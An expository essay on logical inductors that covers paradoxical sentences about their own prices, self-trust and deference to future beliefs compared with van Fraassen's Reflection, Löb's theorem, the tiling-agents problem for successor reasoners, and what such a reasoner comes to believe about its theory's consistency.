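Philosophers often respond to a proposed solution of the Liar by building a new sentence from the solution. A logical inductor prices χ_n at about 80 cents, so we might try a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is not between 79 and 81 cents. This sentence is easier to price than χ_n, because the reasoner can price it at nearly $1 and be right. Its price could also settle near 79 or 81 cents.

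Two sentences can refer to each other's prices. Let α_n be true if and only if β_n costs less than 50 cents on day n, and let β_n be true if and only if α_n costs at least 50 cents that day. If β_n cost clearly less than 50 cents on a late day, α_n would be true and cost nearly $1, so β_n would also be true and cost nearly $1, a contradiction. If β_n cost clearly more than 50 cents, both sentences would be false and cost nearly nothing, again a contradiction. The price of β_n therefore approaches 50 cents. The price of α_n does too, because if it were clearly above or below 50 cents, β_n would cost nearly $1 or nearly nothing.

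A more serious attempt at a paradox uses certainty as the threshold. Let κ_n be equivalent to "my price for this sentence on day n is not exactly $1". A similar sentence, "my probability is not 1", leads to a contradiction for a reasoner that is certain of everything its own system proves. The theorem above doesn't cover κ_n because it requires p to be below 1, but the same bundle shows that the price of κ_n approaches $1. If the price were 99 cents, κ_n would be true and a trader could buy it for less than its $1 payout.

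The price also can't be exactly $1 on infinitely many days. Suppose a trader sells Ind_δn(P_n(κ_n) > 1 − δ_n) shares of κ_n on each day n, with δ_n = 2^(−n). If κ_n is true, the trader loses at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, so its total losses never exceed $1. If the price is exactly $1, κ_n is false and the trader gains $1. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. So κ_n is true on all but finitely many days, and the reasoner is almost, but not completely, certain of it.

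All these sentences are about prices that Γ can calculate. A sentence about the limiting price P_∞ is different, because no program can compute P_∞. Let μ be equivalent to "P_∞(μ) < 1/2". Γ may be unable to prove which side of 1/2 the limiting price falls on, and then the bundles in the proof of paradox resistance need not be worthless in every consistent world. The proof therefore doesn't show that the price of μ approaches 1/2, although this doesn't produce a contradiction.

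Even ordinary sentences about limiting prices can cause difficulties. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* poses the open question of whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has two properties: Peano arithmetic proves that all its limiting prices exist, and its current price for each sentence approaches its current estimate of that sentence's limiting price.

The post considers a reasoner that would set all its prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever became inconsistent. The process never does, but the rule allows Peano arithmetic to prove that the prices have limits. The price of a theorem such as 1 + 1 = 2 approaches $1. But the reasoner's estimate of that theorem's limiting price approaches the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, because the limit would be 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so this probability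 stays below 1, and the reasoner continues to doubt that it will stay nearly certain of 1 + 1 = 2.

A reply to the post proposes a reasoner that would switch to some other consistent set of sentences if it found a contradiction. The reply's author later marked a step in the proof as false and wrote that the construction appears to be broken.

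## Why the reasoner defers to its future beliefs

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices, both today's and those it will set on later days. An old question about people is how their present beliefs should relate to the ones they expect to hold later, and part of the answer is simple for a coherent reasoner who learns from evidence.

Suppose a detective thinks it 60% likely that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. Tomorrow a laboratory will report whether her fingerprints are on the knife, and the detective gives each result an even chance. If the prints are there, he will be 90% sure that she did it, and if they aren't, he will be 30% sure. The average of the two later probabilities is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.6, which is his probability today. In general, if e is the evidence he might find, then

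P(A) = P(A | e) · P(e) + P(A | not e) · P(not e).

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities he may hold later, weighted by how likely he is to hold each one. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, if he knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince him of Scarlet's guilt, he is already convinced.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle in 1984, which he called Reflection:

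P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r, provided that P_now gives the condition a probability above 0.

Under reflection, if the detective supposes that he will be 90% sure of Scarlet's guilt tomorrow, he should be 90% sure of it on that supposition. Reflection implies the averaging rule, but a reasoner can satisfy the averaging rule while completely distrusting his later self. If the detective suspects that the laboratory will mix up its two reports without his noticing, he might give Scarlet's guilt a probability of 30% on the supposition that he will be 90% sure, and 90% on the supposition that he will be 30% sure. These probabilities also average 60%, so he satisfies the averaging rule but violates reflection.

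The classical argument doesn't apply directly to a logical inductor. Its prices change because the deductive process proves more sentences and its traders gain and lose money, not because it learns which of several listed results occurred. Its prices on a given day may also violate the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems showing that the inductor still comes to trust its later prices.

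### Choosing a later day

The theorems compare the reasoner's beliefs on day n with its beliefs on a later day f(n). The function f must be a deferral function, which means that f(n) is always greater than n and that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The time limit therefore depends on the later day, not on day n. The functions n + 1, 2n and 2^n all qualify. A function that gives n + 1 if some extremely remote digit of π is even, and n + 2 otherwise, doesn't qualify unless there is a fast way to compute that digit.

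This condition lets a trader detect when day f(n) has arrived. On day m, it can run the program for f on every n below m for a limited number of steps and check whether any result equals m. The simplest choice is a strictly increasing f, so that each later day corresponds to only one earlier day.

The later day's number may be too long to write down on day n. If f(n) = 2^(2^n), then f(10) has 309 digits, and the length roughly doubles each time n goes up by one. The sentences therefore refer to the later day as the output of the program f on input n. Γ can prove that this description and the written-out number refer to the same day.

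### No expected change

Let X_n be an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1, and let E_n be the reasoner's expectation on day n, the average of prices defined earlier. The basic theorem about future beliefs is

E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)") → 0.

On late days, the reasoner's estimate of X_n is close to its estimate of the value it will give X_n on day f(n). It can't keep giving the X_n low values while expecting to give them high values tomorrow.

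If X_n is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem becomes a statement about probabilities:

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") → 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this "no expected net update". The price may still change a lot. For example, if φ_n is the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, its price moves from about 10 cents to nearly $0 or $1 once the deductive process works out the digit. The reasoner expects this change, but it gives $1 only a 10% chance, so the expected later price is still 10 cents.

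If the reasoner can predict the price it will later give a sentence, it has to adopt that price now. Suppose it has learned that sentences of a certain kind always cost about 70 cents on day f(n). Then it prices them at about 70 cents on day n, even if it doesn't know why they will cost that much.

### Buying today and selling later

If the reasoner did not defer to its future beliefs, a trader could profit. For example, on day n, φ_n might cost 40 cents while a contract that pays whatever φ_n costs on day f(n) sells for 55 cents. The contract is a bundle of shares in sentences such as "φ_n costs more than 30 cents on day f(n)", just as an expectation is an average of prices. A trader could buy a share of φ_n and sell one contract, which would leave it with 15 cents in cash.

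On day f(n), the trader sells its share of φ_n at the current price, q, and buys back the contract. The contract now refers to the reasoner's current price for φ_n, which the reasoner can estimate accurately, so the contract also costs about q. The two amounts cancel, and the trader keeps about 15 cents whatever q is.

A trader who bets on self-reports has to wait for the deductive process to settle its bets. This trader holds nothing after day f(n), so its profit is the same in every possible world, even if the deductive process never settles φ_n. Before day f(n), it risks being 85 cents behind in a world where φ_n is false and the contract pays $1. It can limit its losses by having only one such pair of trades open at a time, so it would exploit the market if the price difference kept recurring. When the contract is cheaper than φ_n, the trader makes the opposite trades.

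The published proof has the same two parts. It applies the result about same-day expectations on day f(n), then uses a theorem called preemptive learning to carry the conclusion back to day n. Preemptive learning says that if each φ_n has a price of at least p on some day from day n onwards, then for any ε > 0, its price on day n is below p − ε for only finitely many n. Otherwise a trader would buy early and sell at the higher price. A matching result holds for prices that fall to p or less, and both results extend to bundles of shares.

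Consider a bundle that pays X_n minus the reasoner's expectation of X_n on day f(n). On day f(n), its price is close to 0, so its highest price from day n onwards is at least about 0 and its lowest is at most about 0. Preemptive learning implies that its price on day n approaches 0 as n grows, which is the theorem.

A Dutch strategy is a plan for making a sure profit from someone by betting with them at different times, and van Fraassen used one to defend Reflection. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookie can also make a sure profit by betting with each of a husband and wife who disagree, and that this doesn't show that either is irrational. Perhaps a person's present and future selves can also disagree without either being irrational.

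The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because deference to later prices follows from the logical induction criterion, which already counts profits from trading with the reasoner on different days. Someone who thinks such profits don't reveal a fault in the reasoner can accept the proof and still deny that every rational person must meet the criterion.

### Trust that depends on the later belief

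The detective who suspects a mix-up shows that an absence of expected change is not enough for trust. The next theorem rules out his attitude by giving different weights to different later prices. Let w_1, w_2, w_3, … be market-generable weights between 0 and 1. Then

E_n("X_n · w_f(n)") − E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n)") → 0.

The weight w_f(n) may depend continuously on any price up to and including day f(n), so it can depend on the later belief itself. For example, suppose the detective thinks his later probability that Scarlet is guilty is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, and w_f(n) is close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If he now thinks Scarlet is only 30% likely to be guilty in the case where he later becomes 90% sure of it, the first expectation is about 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 and the second is about 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. A logical inductor can't keep such a gap between the two expectations.

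A trader would exploit such a gap by buying the cheaper of two contracts on day n and selling the other. One contract pays X_n · w_f(n), and the other pays E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n). On day f(n), the trader can read the weight from the market. If the weight is 1, the contracts pay X_n and the reasoner's current expectation of X_n, which now have about the same price. A weight of 1/2 halves the value of both contracts, and a weight of 0 makes both worthless. In each case, the trader can close its position without a loss and keep the difference in price from day n.

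Garrabrant and colleagues take X_n to be the value of a bundle of goods and services, and let the weight test whether the reasoner will value it at more than 70 cents. Dividing both expectations by the expected weight gives, roughly,

E_now(X | E_later(X) > 0.7) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) | E_later(X) > 0.7).

So if the reasoner supposes that it will value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its estimate of the bundle's value is the value it expects to assign then.

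The division only makes sense if the expected weight doesn't shrink towards 0. Suppose the theorem's error on some day is 0.005. The conditional estimates then differ by at most 0.01 if the reasoner gives the condition a probability of 50%, but can differ by 0.5 if it gives the condition a probability of 1%. A logical inductor therefore need not have sensible opinions about what to believe if its later prices are ones it considers extremely unlikely.

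The fourth theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, is about sentences and thresholds. Write Q_n for the later price P_f(n)(φ_n), and let α_n be the ramp indicator Ind_δn(Q_n > p_n), where the thresholds p_n are market-generable and the widths δ_n are efficiently computable. Then there are errors ε_n approaching 0 such that

E_n("1(φ_n) · α_n") ≥ p_n · E_n("α_n") − ε_n.

If we read multiplication by α_n as supposing that Q_n is above p_n, the inequality means that the reasoner's probability for φ_n, supposing that its later probability for φ_n will exceed p_n, is at least about p_n. This is because the previous theorem lets us replace the truth value of φ_n with the later price Q_n in the expectation on the left, and Q_n is above p_n whenever α_n is positive.

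Suppose the reasoner now thinks φ_n unlikely and prices it at 10 cents, but gives an 8% chance to its later price being clearly above 95 cents. The theorem then requires the reasoner to give a probability of at least about 7.6% to φ_n being true and its later price being that high. So the reasoner doubts φ_n mainly because it doubts that it will come to believe φ_n, and it doesn't expect to be convinced wrongly.

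### Why self-trust needs a ramp

It would be simpler to use a plain yes-or-no condition, such as "my later price is at least 50 cents", but self-trust would then be false. Let φ_n be a sentence such that

Γ proves: φ_n ↔ P_f(n)(φ_n) < 0.5.

This is a paradoxical sentence about a future price. On day f(n), the sentence's price is very close to 50 cents. Since the reasoner expects no net change, the sentence's price on day n also approaches 50 cents.

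If the later price is exactly 50 cents, then φ_n is false, and the reasoner can know this implication today. Γ refutes every sentence of the form "φ_n is true and φ_n costs at least 50 cents on day f(n)", so the prices of these sentences on day n approach 0. But the reasoner gives a probability of about 50% to the later price being at least 50 cents, because that is the negation of φ_n. Self-trust with a sharp threshold would therefore require the combined sentence to cost at least about 0.5 · 0.5, or 25 cents, when its correct price is close to 0.

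If the reasoner instead supposes that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, its probability for φ_n stays at about 50%, because it was already nearly certain that the price would be that close. The weighted theorem gives the same answer with a continuous weight that is 1 near 50 cents and falls to 0 at 49 and 51 cents. The reasoner therefore trusts its later price, but it also knows that φ_n is false if that price is at or above the threshold.

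The ramp version of self-trust holds for this sentence without conflict because both sides of the inequality approach 0. With p_n = 0.5, the weight α_n is positive only if the later price is above 50 cents, so φ_n is false whenever α_n is positive. The left side therefore approaches 0, and the expected value of α_n must approach 0 as well. This means the reasoner expects its later price to exceed 50 cents by at most a vanishing fraction of δ_n, even if δ_n is 2^(−n).

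No trader can enforce the sharp version, because trades have to be continuous.

The same problem affects Reflection in a coherent reasoner. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* considers the version in which "now" and "later" are the same moment, which van Fraassen regarded as uncontroversial, and proves it inconsistent with basic axioms for probability when sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Like the paper's argument about certainty, the proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "my probability for λ is below 1". If the reasoner gave any positive probability to the condition that its probability for λ is exactly 1, Reflection would require λ to have probability 1 given that condition, although λ is then false. So the condition has probability 0, and since it is equivalent to the negation of λ, λ has probability 1. Because this has been proved from the axioms, the reasoner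 must also be certain of the condition, which contradicts the condition having probability 0.

Van Fraassen's original principle also has this problem, even though it refers to a later time. According to the same paper, a reasoner who receives no new evidence between two moments may keep its probabilities unchanged, and the principle then reduces to the same-time version.

Using ranges instead of exact values doesn't remove the inconsistency if the ranges have sharp edges. Campbell-Moore proved that it is also inconsistent to require a reasoner's probability for φ to lie between a and b, inclusive, given that its later probability does. The sentence φ_n above conflicts with this requirement because it is false whenever its later price lies between 50 cents and $1, inclusive. The theorems about logical inductors avoid this conflict because their weights rise gradually from 0 at the edge of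 a range.

### How much better the reasoner expects to do

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as learning to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. We can make "more" precise by asking how inaccurate the reasoner expects each price to be. A common measure is the squared error, which for a price of 60 cents is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if φ_n is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if φ_n is false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a result about squared errors, but we can derive one from the weighted theorem.

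Below, P stands for the current price P_n(φ_n), Q for the later price P_f(n)(φ_n), and T for the variable that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. The equations hold up to errors that approach 0 as n grows.

The expected error of the current price is

E_n((T − P)²) = E_n(T²) − 2P · E_n(T) + P² = P − P².

This uses the fact that T² = T, since T is 0 or 1, and that the reasoner's expectation of T is P.

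For the later price, the calculation involves the product of T and Q. The weighted theorem, with T as the variable and Q as the weight, gives E_n(T · Q) = E_n(Q²). Therefore

E_n((T − Q)²) = E_n(T) − 2E_n(T · Q) + E_n(Q²) = P − E_n(Q²).

The expected error falls by E_n(Q²) − P². Since the reasoner's expectation of the later price Q is today's price P, this difference is the variance of Q, which measures how widely Q may vary around P.

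For example, suppose φ_n costs 60 cents today, and the reasoner thinks it equally likely to cost 90 or 30 cents on day f(n). The expected error of today's price is 0.6 − 0.6² = 0.24. The average of 0.9² and 0.3² is 0.45, so the expected error of the later price is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the later price, which is 0.3² because both possible prices are 30 cents away from 60 cents.

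The conditions of the weighted theorem hold here. T and Q both lie between 0 and 1. If f is strictly increasing, we can set the weight for day m to that day's price of φ_n when m = f(n), and to 0 when no n satisfies f(n) = m. A trader can write down this rule quickly and the market supplies the price, so the weights are market-generable. On day f(n), the reasoner's expectation of T is close to Q, as the calculation requires. The other steps use linearity of expectation, whose coefficients may include the market price P.

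The result describes what the reasoner expects, so on a particular day the later price may still be less accurate than today's.

A similar calculation shows that, for any other forecast G between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with prices up to day f(n), the expected error of G is the expected error of the later price Q plus E_n((Q − G)²). In the example, splitting the difference between today's price and the later one gives a forecast of 75 cents when the later price is 90 and 45 cents when it is 30. This forecast is always 15 cents away from the later price, so its expected error is 0.15 + 0.0225 = 0.1725. The reasoner expects to do better by adopting its later price in full than by mixing in any of its present opinion.

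Paradoxical sentences again show why G must be continuous. If φ_n is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents, the reasoner expects an error of about 0.25 from both its current and its later price. The rule "forecast 1 if the later price is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise" has no error. The reasoner knows that this rule is more accurate than its later price, but no continuous rule can match the rule's accuracy.

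When every φ_n is the same sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, the expected improvement disappears. The reasoner's probability for that sentence converges, so on late enough days it hardly changes between day n and day f(n), and the reasoner learns to expect this. The improvement persists only for sequences that keep introducing new questions, such as ever more remote digits of π.

### Letting the later self decide

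Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a condition called Total Trust for deferring to an expert, who could be one's own future self. It requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_now(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

You totally trust an expert if, on learning only that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some number, your own estimate would be at least that number too. "Deference Done Better" proves that this condition, called Total Trust, is equivalent to preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of your own. The condition is designed for modest experts, who aren't certain that they deserve deference. Ordinary Reflection fails for such experts.

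The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Adam Elga's alternative for deferring to an ideally rational person who doesn't know that she is ideal. One should adopt the probability she would have if she learned that she was ideal, rather than her actual probability. Dorst and his co-authors consider principles of this type too weak, since someone can satisfy them while regarding the supposed expert as reliably wrong.

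The self-trust theorem has nearly the same form as Total Trust, and the weighted theorem extends it from sentences to variables. But a logical inductor doesn't satisfy Total Trust, even approximately, because Total Trust has a sharp threshold. Given that the reasoner will assign the paradoxical sentence φ_n a probability of at least 1/2, its probability for φ_n approaches 0, while Total Trust requires at least 1/2.

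This affects decisions. Suppose someone offers to trade one share of φ_n at 50 cents, and today's reasoner can leave the choice to its later self, which will buy if its price is at least 50 cents and sell otherwise. If the later self buys, φ_n is false, and it loses 50 cents. If it sells, φ_n is true, so it receives 50 cents but owes $1, and again loses 50 cents. Today's reasoner learns to expect this loss, whereas it would expect to break even if it bought or sold today, so it prefers not to delegate.

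The loss nearly disappears if the later self trades an amount that varies continuously with its price. It could buy one share at 51 cents or more, sell one at 49 cents or less, and trade proportionally smaller amounts in between. On late days the price is so close to 50 cents that the later self would trade almost nothing. The reasoner can therefore safely delegate choices that depend continuously on its later beliefs. For an all-or-nothing choice, it matters whether the facts depend on which side of the threshold its later belief falls on.

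### Reasons to distrust a later self

Most objections to Reflection come from cases where someone expects to reason badly. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* repeats an example from Christensen about a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tomorrow shouldn't be confident now that she can fly, even on the supposition that she will be confident tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens would enchant him and so had no reason to defer to what he would think while listening.

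Even the averaging rule can fail when a rational person expects to forget something. A woman eating spaghetti is certain of what she is having for dinner, but she knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will give spaghetti a probability of perhaps 10%. She shouldn't lower her confidence now, so her present probability differs from the one she expects to have later.

Logical induction rules out forgetting by design. The deductive process never removes a sentence from its list, and the algorithm uses all earlier prices. If the reasoner repeatedly let the prices of proved theorems fall, a trader could exploit the market by buying them at those low prices.

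The criterion also excludes recurring episodes like the drug. Suppose something set all prices to zero on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on. A trader could get shares in proved sentences for nothing each time, so the market would not be a logical inductor. A single episode is allowed, because a logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes. If its prices are all zero on day 23 only, the theorems about self-trust don't require it to defer to those prices on day 22. If it has somehow worked out what will happen, it can ignore those prices, as the critics of Reflection recommend.

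The theorems also concern the number that the reasoner's program would produce if it ran correctly, which is what P_f(n)(φ_n) refers to. A computer that is damaged or has been tampered with might display a different number, and the theorems don't require the reasoner to trust such a machine.

R. A. Briggs argued in 2009 that Reflection holds for people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will revise their beliefs properly in response. A logical inductor is in a similar position because its deductive process lists only theorems and its traders gradually remove any bias that an efficient method can detect. The self-trust theorems therefore do not refute the counterexamples to Reflection, but those counterexamples can apply to a logical inductor only finitely often.

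Doubt about one's present judgment raises a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who has diagnosed an embolism and is then reminded that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She seems right to think she is overconfident. But if she is coherent and knows her own probabilities, she can't think this. If she already knows that her probability for an embolism is 80%, conditioning on that fact leaves it at 80%. The entry concludes that, if self-doubt is described this way, a rational person can't first doubt her judgment and then revise it.

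A logical inductor is in much the same position on late days. The doctor's doubt would correspond to a price of 80 cents for φ_n and only 60 cents for "φ_n is true and costs between 79 and 81 cents today". But the reasoner is nearly certain that φ_n's price is in that range, so the two prices must be close. Evidence of poor judgment has to change the price of φ_n itself. If the reasoner has been overpricing similar sentences, traders who sell them make money and push the price of φ_n down, without the reasoner first believing that its current price is too high.

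The reasoner can still distrust itself in one way. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. According to the encyclopedia entry, a coherent person with a decent knowledge of her own beliefs can't believe that she is an anti-expert. But if believing φ_n means giving it a probability of at least 50%, Γ proves that the reasoner will be an anti-expert about the paradoxical φ_n on day f(n), and the reasoner can be certain of this. This isn't contradictory because, even on day f(n), the reasoner can't tell whether its probability for φ_n is just below 50% or not.

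## Why a proof system cannot trust itself and what a logical inductor believes instead

A logical inductor learns to defer to the prices it will set later. A reasoner that accepts only what a theory Γ proves can't defer to its later proofs in the same way. It may know that everything it accepts will be a theorem of Γ, but it can't prove the general rule that every theorem of Γ is true.

### Löb's theorem

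A proof in Γ is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check whether a string is one. The language of arithmetic can therefore express "Γ proves φ", which we write as □φ. Γ is consistent if it doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the sentence "not □(0 = 1)" expresses the consistency of Γ. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if Γ is consistent, it doesn't prove this sentence.

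Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If Γ proves □φ → φ, then Γ proves φ.

The implication □φ → φ means that if Γ proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

To prove the theorem, suppose that Γ proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which Γ proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is "if Γ proves this sentence, then φ".
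2. If Γ proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proof of ψ. So it proves φ. Γ can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Since Γ also proves □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That implication is equivalent to ψ, so Γ proves ψ.
5. Γ can check this proof too, so it proves □ψ. By step 3, it proves φ.

Step 2 relies on two facts that Γ can prove about its own proofs. If Γ proves both A and A → B, then it proves B, and if Γ proves A, then it proves □A.

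Gödel's theorem follows if we take φ to be 0 = 1. The implication "if Γ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "Γ doesn't prove 0 = 1", because 0 = 1 is false. So if Γ proved its own consistency, it would prove 0 = 1.

The implication □φ → φ is still true for every φ. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, so everything it proves is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove the implication only when it can prove φ itself.

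### The obstacle for successors

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for a reasoner that wants to hand over its work to a successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if both use the same axioms, the reasoner can trust its successor by proving that whatever the successor concludes will be true. Löb's theorem usually prevents such a proof.

Suppose a reasoner operates a machine with many buttons and presses a button only after proving in Γ that it is safe. The reasoner considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's program, the reasoner can prove that if the successor presses button b, then Γ proves "b is safe". To approve of the successor, the reasoner must also prove that if Γ proves "b is safe", then b is safe. It can prove this only for buttons it can already prove safe.

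If the reasoner checked every button in advance, it wouldn't need a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the principle that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the original reasoner can't predict.

Another option is to give the successor a weaker theory. If we add the axiom "every button that Γ proves safe is safe" to Γ, a reasoner using the enlarged theory can approve of a successor that uses Γ. But Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory, so the reasoner still can't approve of a successor that uses the same enlarged theory. A chain of ten generations would need ten theories, each weaker than the one before.

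*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) proposes a different standard, in which the reasoner proves that its successor will have safety proofs, rather than proving that the successor's actions are safe. This avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks. If everything Γ proves is true, the actions will still be safe. The post describes the method as likely to be brittle.

### What a logical inductor believes about its theory

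A logical inductor can become confident of things that Γ never proves. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let c_n be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Γ has f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P_n(c_n) → 1.

This follows from provability induction. Γ can prove each c_n by listing every string of up to f(n) symbols and checking that none is a proof of a contradiction. If f(n) is 1,000 and the alphabet has 20 symbols, there are more than 10^1,300 strings to check. But c_n is short because it can refer to f(n) as the output of a program, so the reasoner learns to believe these sentences long before anyone could finish the checks.

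"Γ is consistent" is a stronger claim, because it covers proofs of every length at once. By Gödel's theorem, Γ doesn't prove it. If everything Γ proves is true, as with Peano arithmetic, Γ doesn't refute it either. The limiting price of an undecided sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, so the reasoner never becomes certain that its theory is consistent.

The two results are compatible because some worlds consistent with Γ contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Such a world can contain a "proof" of a contradiction that is a non-standard number of symbols long. The deductive process can rule out proofs of 10 symbols, 1,000 symbols or any other ordinary length, but it never rules out this world, which keeps the price of "Γ is inconsistent" from falling to 0.

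The same distinction applies to other programs that run forever. If a program never halts but Γ can't prove this, the limiting price of "the program halts" is above 0, but the day-n price of "the program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows. Consistency is the case where the program searches for a proof of a contradiction.

A consistent theory can even prove that it is inconsistent. One example is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" added, which is consistent by Gödel's theorem. The probability that a logical inductor over this theory assigns to the theory's consistency converges to 0, but for any computable function f, the inductor still learns to expect no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols.

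The criterion only loosely constrains where between 0 and 1 the limiting price lies. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for an undecided sentence it is at least C · 2^(−κ) and at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ). κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the sentence, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sentence. Each extra bit halves the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1. For the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the bound allows a limiting price of either 40 cents or 99.9 cents.

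The reasoner can still consider what would follow if its theory Γ were consistent. Its conditional price for φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. Conditioning on "Γ is consistent" therefore produces a logical inductor for a stronger theory.

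That stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so we could add another axiom saying that it is consistent, and so on without end. For Peano arithmetic, the whole infinite list of axioms is consistent. A logical inductor gives the list a positive probability, meaning that its limiting probability for "the first n axioms are all true" never falls below some fixed ε > 0, however large n is. A reasoner that treated the axioms as independent coin flips would instead give the first ten a joint probability of less than 0.1%, and the probability would shrink towards 0 as the list grew.

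### Why trusting every theory is not enough

The result about finite proofs also holds for theories other than Γ. If ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect that no proof from ZFC of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can verify each case because checking a proof only involves manipulating symbols.

On their own, Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive. A program could satisfy them by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But that program would also trust inconsistent theories, possibly for a very long time. A logical inductor learns to distrust them early:

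If Γ'_1, Γ'_2, Γ'_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "Γ'_n is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1.

For example, let Γ'_n be Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "prg(n) = 5", where prg is the earlier slow program that only outputs 0, 1 or 2. The naive program assumes each theory is consistent until it finds the contradiction, which may take about as long as running prg on input n. The logical inductor learns from the earlier theories that such axioms lead to contradictions. For large enough n, its price for "Γ'_n is inconsistent" is close to $1 by day n.

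This theorem again follows from provability induction, because Γ can verify any proof of a contradiction. It doesn't cover sequences that mix consistent and inconsistent theories. If no efficient method can predict which theories are consistent, the reasoner can't sort them early.

### Why Löb's argument fails for prices

Löb's theorem prevents a prover from establishing in general that if Γ proves φ, then φ is true. A logical inductor's self-trust looks similar. The inductor learns that φ_n has a probability of at least about p, supposing its later price for φ_n will be above p. Trying to repeat Löb's proof with prices shows why this is harmless.

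Let "believing" a sentence mean pricing it at 90 cents or more on day f(n), where f is now a deferral function. On late days the price of 0 = 1 is close to zero, and Γ can calculate that price. Γ therefore proves "if the reasoner believes 0 = 1 on day f(n), then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for this kind of belief, Γ would prove 0 = 1.

Löb's sentence ψ becomes ψ_n, which is equivalent to "if ψ_n costs at least 90 cents on day f(n), then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, ψ_n is equivalent to "ψ_n costs less than 90 cents on day f(n)". ψ_n is therefore a paradoxical sentence, and its price on day f(n) approaches 90 cents as n grows.

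Löb's proof requires that whenever the reasoner believes ψ_n, it also believes that it believes ψ_n. But "ψ_n costs at least 90 cents" is the negation of ψ_n, so that sentence costs only about 10 cents. On a day when the price of ψ_n is exactly 90 cents or very slightly more, the reasoner believes ψ_n without believing that it does. The argument therefore stops at step 2 and gives the reasoner no reason to believe 0 = 1.

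Combining beliefs also weakens them, which doesn't happen with proofs. A coherent reasoner who gives A a probability of 90%, and "if A, then B" a probability of 90%, may give B a probability of only 80%. Demski (2023) points out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that attempts to use this step with probabilities usually end in a weaker belief than they started with.

Another difference between provability and price is that the price of 0 = 1 on day f(n) can be computed by running the reasoner's program. Γ can therefore prove that the reasoner won't come to believe 0 = 1 by that day. But Γ can't prove that Γ itself will never prove 0 = 1, because that is a claim about an unlimited search for proofs.

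Self-trust also doesn't require the later belief to be right. Let φ_n be the claim that a remote, unpredictable digit of π is not a 7, and choose f(n) so that day f(n) comes before the deductive process has worked out the digit. The price on day f(n) is then about 90 cents, but the claim is false in about one case in ten. So "if φ_n costs at least 85 cents on day f(n), then φ_n is true" is sometimes false, and Γ doesn't prove it in general. Self-trust only requires φ_n to have a probability of at least about 85%, conditional on its price being at least 85 cents on day f(n). Relatedly, Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that someone can think her belief about x is very probably accurate while giving x itself a low probability.

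The self-trust theorem holds along sequences, with errors that approach zero, whereas Löb's theorem requires an exact implication for a particular sentence. A logical inductor also doesn't have to prove that it satisfies the self-trust theorem. It defers to its later prices because a trader could otherwise exploit it. The published proof of the self-trust theorem assumes that Γ is consistent, which Γ can't prove.

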